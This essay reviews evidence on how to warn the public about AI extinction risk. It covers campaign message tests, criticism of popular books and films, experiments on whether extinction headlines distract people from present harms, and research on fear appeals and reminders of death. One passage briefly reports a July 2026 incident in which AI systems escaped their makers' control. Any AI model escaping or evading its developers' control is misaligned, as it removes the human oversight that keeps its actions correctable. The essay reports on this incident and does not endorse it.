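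The second argument is stronger. King's College London found that more than half of the public supported guaranteed retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and a tax on companies that replace workers with it. Those are reasonable responses to unemployment, but they would do little to stop a company from training a system it can't control. A town that refuses a data centre may only send it to the next town, although computing power could become scarcer if enough towns refuse. Public support for broader rules is more relevant to the risk of uncontrolled AI. Two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development.

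Some campaigners hope that people who join because they worry about jobs will later come to care about extinction, much as some people become vegan for the environment and later adopt the moral argument. That would answer the institute's objection, but nobody seems to have tested whether it happens with AI. Social Change Lab's petition can't show this, because it was for AI regulation in general and counted someone who signed over water use the same as someone who wanted a ban on superintelligence.

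A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a campaign about the environment gets 30 signatures per 100 readers and one about extinction gets 21.4, as in the invented example above. If the only goal is to reduce extinction risk, the environmental campaign is better when:

value of an environmental signature ÷ value of an extinction signature > 21.4 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.71

So for the environmental campaign to match the extinction campaign, each of its signatures must reduce extinction risk at least 71% as much as an extinction signature does. If the extinction message were only a seventh as effective as the environmental one at getting signatures, the threshold would be 14%. Someone who accepts the experiment's numbers but thinks data-centre rules hardly affect extinction risk could prefer the extinction campaign in either case.

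The evidence that blunt speakers win trust is weak. Soares's talk at Harvard persuaded some of his listeners, but they had chosen to come, and there was no milder version of the talk for comparison. In Opinium's September poll, 37% of British adults wanted to pause the most powerful systems until there are stronger safeguards, and 18% wanted to stop development. Those numbers are large and followed a month of blunt warnings, but the poll can't show whether the warnings raised them.

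The campaign group ControlAI has persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support a campaign that openly names the risk of extinction. This is a real political result, and it suggests that talk of extinction doesn't scare every politician away. It isn't evidence about ordinary voters, whom Seismic wanted to reach. Lawmakers can meet a campaigner in person and ask questions, and one lawmaker can do more about AI than a thousand petition signers. The institute has mainly aimed its warnings at policymakers, so part of the dispute is about whom to persuade first.

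The right message may also depend on the action a campaigner wants. In an experiment on climate messages, described in Scientific American by some of the researchers, gloomy warnings made people more willing to spread the word but had no effect on their support for policies. The warnings also reduced the effort people put into a task that led to tree planting. A message that gets a video shared could therefore fail to recruit volunteers.

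Sharing content about AI risk does not by itself build an organisation. According to a Waging Nonviolence article (2025), an AI safety movement needs a charismatic leader, a compelling story, money and networks. The article notes that when Hinton said he was worried about the end of humanity, the news moved on to other topics.

Some funders accept either approach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship for online creators, including former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about books. Fellows had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, and either workplace automation or the risk of catastrophe counted.

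Events since the two message tests may also have changed the choice. Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings do badly because they are abstract. That was largely true in October 2025, when loss of control had no widely known example. The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 provided one, and it impressed Engagious's focus groups. Like the suicides and the data centres, it was concrete and had already happened, and it involved AI systems escaping their makers' control.

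## Do popular warnings mislead, distract or discourage people?

A warning that gets people to act can still do harm. Critics worry that popular works about advanced AI misinform people, distract them from harms AI already causes, or frighten them so much that they give up.

### Simplified arguments and a confident title

Some of the sharpest complaints about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* come from people who already knew the subject. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that don't quite make sense and premises they don't fully explain. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blogger reports looking forward to a detailed account of how modern AI systems work and why current safety efforts are likely to fail, and being disappointed.

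Collier admits that the book isn't for people like her, who have read millions of words of debate about AI safety, and that she can't guess whether it will convince anyone else. If the book had included a step in the argument that an expert finds missing, a beginner might have stopped reading, but the beginner can't tell that the step is missing.

The certainty of the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a more serious problem. A reader who knows only the title would think the question far more settled than most AI researchers do. Kraus (2025) makes that objection in the title of *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Shariatmadari (2025), in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, answers the book's examples of ignored dangers, such as leaded petrol, with predicted disasters that never came, such as Malthus's population collapse and the Y2K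 computer bug. (Y2K is a doubtful example, because programmers spent years fixing the bug.) He adds that Yudkowsky, one of the book's authors, once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but concedes that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

According to *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky and Soares honestly believe their position, the more moderate campaigners honestly believe theirs, and each side also thinks its own tone is better publicity. Yudkowsky and Soares's book therefore misleads readers about expert opinion only if readers assume the whole field is as confident as the two authors. A researcher could test this by asking readers what share of AI scientists they think would agree with the book, but nobody seems to have done so.

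### Claims that changed on the way

Critics can also overstate what popular warnings claim. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) writes that both *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *AI 2027* assert that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. But the book's claim is conditional, as the "if" in its title shows, and Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity and one in which developers slow down and people survive.

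In their talk "The A.I. Dilemma", Harris and Raskin inaccurately claimed that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction. The figure came from a 2022 AI Impacts survey, but the question covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Only about 160 of the more than 4,000 people AI Impacts contacted answered that version of the question.

Something similar happened to Harris's line in *The AI Doc* about people he knows in AI risk who don't expect their children to see high school. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, a favourable piece on RogerEbert.com, repeats the line and then says "the people who know way more about what could go wrong" fear for their children's existence within a decade. The review thus presents a remark about some of Harris's acquaintances as the opinion of the experts. The film didn't make that claim, but a film-maker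 who includes such a striking line can expect people to repeat it without the qualification.

The same reviewer likes the film because Roher tries more to start a conversation than to reach conclusions. Common Sense Media calls it more of a personal essay than a definitive look at the technology. Book and Film Globe's *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* recommends it as an entry point for laypeople but warns that it is twee. Screen Daily's *The AI Doc Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* finds the results of Roher's personal approach disappointing. The film will mislead viewers less if they take it as one anxious father's tour of the subject than if they take it as a summary of the evidence.

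Another complaint is that warnings about AI borrow from *The Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues think that such films familiarise people with the idea of losing control but also make a takeover seem as fictional as superhero villains. This is plausible for science fiction, since British cinemagoers found climate disasters less likely after watching *The Day After Tomorrow*. The objection is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who describe an AI that kills people with a pandemic. People can also think of the film without dismissing the danger, since participants in Engagious's August focus groups brought up *The Terminator* and still found the risks plausible.

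### Do technologists escape these charges?

The most hostile review of *The AI Doc* is about motives as well as accuracy. Pulliam-Moore (2026), in *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists* in The Verge, complains of "too much access and not enough thought". The chief executives Roher interviewed sell AI, and a film that presents them as people who may save or end the world is good publicity for their products, whatever the director intended. Bender and Hanna make the same complaint about predictions of doom in general.

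This is a reason to distrust company heads more than film-makers, since Roher doesn't sell AI. But a claim can be good advertising and also true. It is also unclear how well the advertising works. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and gives a simpler explanation for why the talk and the investment increased together. ChatGPT attracted the investment, which made people worry about faster development. The paper also discusses OpenAI's agreements restricting what people could say about the company, which covered harms of every kind. OpenAI would have had little reason to restrict talk of extinction if it wanted to use it as publicity.

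Technologists simplify as well. The statement on extinction that hundreds of them signed in 2023 is a single sentence with no argument. When Evan Hubinger put the risk above 10%, readers of the headline couldn't see how he reached that figure. Technologists can describe present systems better than a film director can, because they can correct details that a director would get wrong without noticing. But nobody can work out the probability of human extinction just from knowing how a model works, so an engineer's number can mislead people at least as much as a film can, especially if they assume that somebody calculated it.

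### Five headlines about extinction

An academic in the arts and humanities interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the stories in Max Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's books make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. If people can only worry so much about AI, a vivid story about extinction might leave them less worried about biased algorithms or deepfakes.

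Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, recruited through Prolific and balanced for ideology and gender. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

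Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| What people rated | February 2024: 3,000 Americans | May 2024: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | June 2024: 4,800 Americans |
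|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Extinction headlines do not appear to have distracted people from immediate harms. If they had, the figures for immediate harms would be negative, and only one is. In February, people who had read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms too. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

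The negative figure deserves attention, because it came very close to significance after correction (p = 0.051). The June experiment didn't reproduce it. From the reported p-value of 0.45, the standard error in June was about 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of:

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or about −0.18 to +0.40

Among Americans, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale is unlikely. But the May and June results differ by more than chance would easily explain. Half of the May sample was British, and each person in May rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while people in June rated all of them. Either difference may have affected the results. Repeating the experiment in Britain would be worthwhile.

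The choice of comparison group also matters. People in the control group read nothing about AI, whereas critics fear that newspapers print stories about extinction instead of stories about discrimination. To test that, we would have to compare how worried people are about discrimination after reading about extinction with how worried they are after reading about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, but the regression results in their main text concern the extinction headlines and don't include that comparison.

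Someone can also rate both extinction and deepfakes 8 out of 10, but must choose between them when deciding which charity to support. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses and measured 19 outcomes, including rankings of AI's effects and whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development. Their main text focuses on capability, likelihood and impact, which are weaker evidence of what people would give up.

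Still, this is the best evidence on the subject, and it counts against the idea that scary headlines make individuals stop caring about present harms. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

### Parliaments and newsrooms

The attention of governments and newspapers could be scarce even if individual worry isn't, since a minister has room for only a few bills in a session and a newspaper has one front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, makes this distinction. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, and notes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

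Powerful institutions have taken seriously the possibility that popular warnings distract people. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disputes that editorial. The British House of Lords also considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the Lords thought that catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out, so they weren't asking policymakers to ignore the subject.

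There is little evidence on whether warnings about extinction have distracted people from AI's other dangers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, came five months after the statement on extinction. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests, and it also dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs. That suggests officials can respond to several dangers at once, or even that alarm about one helps get the others onto the agenda. But we can't know what the order would have contained if nobody had mentioned extinction.

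Existential risks ranked near the bottom in Allaham and colleagues' analysis of news coverage, so they hadn't crowded out other risks, though they may still have taken some space from them. A researcher could check this by counting articles about bias and surveillance in the weeks before and after the 2023 statement, and comparing newspapers that covered the statement heavily with those that barely mentioned it. But a big AI story could increase AI coverage overall, and critics and defenders of the warnings would probably disagree about whether a smaller share of a larger total counts as distraction.

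### Fear and something to do about it

In psychology, a fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into protecting themselves. It can also reassure them that the recommended action works (response efficacy), for instance that a vaccine prevents tetanus, or that they are able to do it (self-efficacy), for instance that getting the vaccine is easy.

Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also made a strong case that people could do something effective about the threat. Frightening messages that made this case weakly produced the most defensiveness, such as avoiding the subject. This finding is the basis for the common advice never to scare people without telling them what to do.

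Later work supports the advice but suggests that the danger is smaller. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. They worked better when they also told people that they could act or that acting would help, but they didn't backfire without this. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones. People responded better when the message asked for a one-time action, which is a point in favour of campaigns that ask for a single email.

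Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but individual studies occasionally have. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

Telling people that a recommended action works seems to be much more useful than telling them they can do it. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two kinds of reassurance separately, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Messages that said the action works had an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations on intentions and behaviour, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't mention whether it works. Telling people they could do it made no difference (0.29 with the reassurance and 0.31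 without).

Most of these comparisons were between different studies, and a message that says an action works may differ from other messages in many ways. Only 15 of the 84 papers varied fear and efficacy within the same experiment, and only one of those varied the two kinds of efficacy independently. Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, and the only study that measured behaviour found that adding a fear appeal didn't increase uptake of a tetanus vaccine.

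The biggest difficulty in applying this to AI is that 80% of Bigsby and Albarracín's messages were about health. In the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, the average effect was only 0.06. A tetanus vaccination protects someone whatever other people do, whereas writing to a politician about AI protects them only if many others write too, the politician acts, and the resulting law works.

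### Reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues use terror management theory to argue that people dismiss warnings of extinction because the warnings remind them of death. They suggest that AI safety campaigners misjudge this reaction because the campaigners themselves are unusual. They write that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" such a message.

In a typical experiment on the theory, some people write about their own death and others about something else, such as watching television. Everyone then reads one essay that praises their country and one that criticises it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will defend their culture by favouring the patriotic writer more strongly.

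*Many Labs 4* (2019) reports a project led by Richard Klein that repeated a classic version of this experiment with 2,220 people in 21 laboratories and couldn't reproduce the effect under any conditions. The original result may have been a fluke, or it may depend on conditions nobody has identified. Most of the analyses in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* gave evidence against the effect. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) also failed to reproduce it in a series of studies, reported in *Not so terrifying after all?* The two experiments in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, the larger of which had 784 participants, didn't reproduce it either.

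Hundreds of published studies did find the effect, but journals prefer positive results. *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?* (2022) estimates that only about 14% of all the tests researchers ran, including unpublished ones, would have been significant. That puts a limit on how many of the significant results are false. Suppose researchers ran 1,000 tests and 140 were significant. Tests of an effect that doesn't exist come out significant 5% of the time. The worst case is that 905 tests were of this kind and produced about 45 false positives, while the other 95 tests all detected something real:

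45 ÷ 140 ≈ 32%

So up to 32% of the significant results could be false, or up to 71% at the pessimistic end of the estimate. But Benjamin, Chen and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Using P-Curve to Find Evidential Value in the Terror Management Literature* that the effect is real but much smaller than people had believed.

One part of the theory has held up. Rife (2025), in *Registered Replication Report Study 3 From Trafimow and Hughes 2012*, reports that reminders of death made thoughts of death come to mind more easily in a study of 3,447 people across 22 laboratories. But the thoughts were strongest straight after the reminder. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* points out that this contradicts the usual account, in which people first suppress such thoughts, which then return later.

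Even if all the experiments had worked, they would be indirect evidence about AI warnings, because favouring a patriotic essay isn't the same as ignoring a message. Tannenbaum and colleagues have more direct evidence, because people in 89 of their 248 samples saw a message that used the word "death". They tested three predictions from terror management theory about when such messages work better or worse, and found support for none. If people's first reaction is to push the subject away, the messages should have worked better after a delay, but they didn't.

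Most of those messages were about one person dying from something like smoking, and people may react differently to a message about everyone dying. But newcomers to the subject at Soares's Harvard talk didn't shut it out, though they had chosen to spend an evening on human extinction and may have been less squeamish than most.

### What a viewer can do after *The AI Doc*

Roher ends his documentary with the hope that people can still change what happens. A viewer could fairly complain that this makes the audience responsible while the executives in the film go back to building AI.

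Research on reminders of death gives little reason to expect viewers to stop paying attention because Roher's film mentions extinction. According to Engadget, Roher argues that human-level AI isn't inevitable and that the public can push back. That tells viewers they have some power, but Bigsby and Albarracín's results on fear appeals suggest it would help more to show them a particular kind of pressure that has worked.

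Engadget's reviewer offers weak evidence that public pressure works, including Microsoft's plans to reduce the number of AI features in Windows and OpenAI's decision to close its video app, Sora. The reviewer admits that Sora may have closed because it was expensive to run, and a company that drops an unpopular feature may keep training more powerful models.

Yudkowsky and Soares name a measure they think would work, an international ban, but no reader can bring one about alone. The YouTube channel Siliconversations asked viewers only to email a representative. That request was clear, but viewers did not know whether an email would make any difference.

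A distributor could test the complaint about *The AI Doc* by randomly assigning audiences to see either the existing ending or one with a few extra minutes about a case in which public pressure changed a law or a company's plans. A week later, researchers could ask both groups what they had done and whether they thought it would help. Whether people think their actions would help matters as much as how frightened they were, because *The Day After* left viewers less confident that their own political actions could prevent a war.
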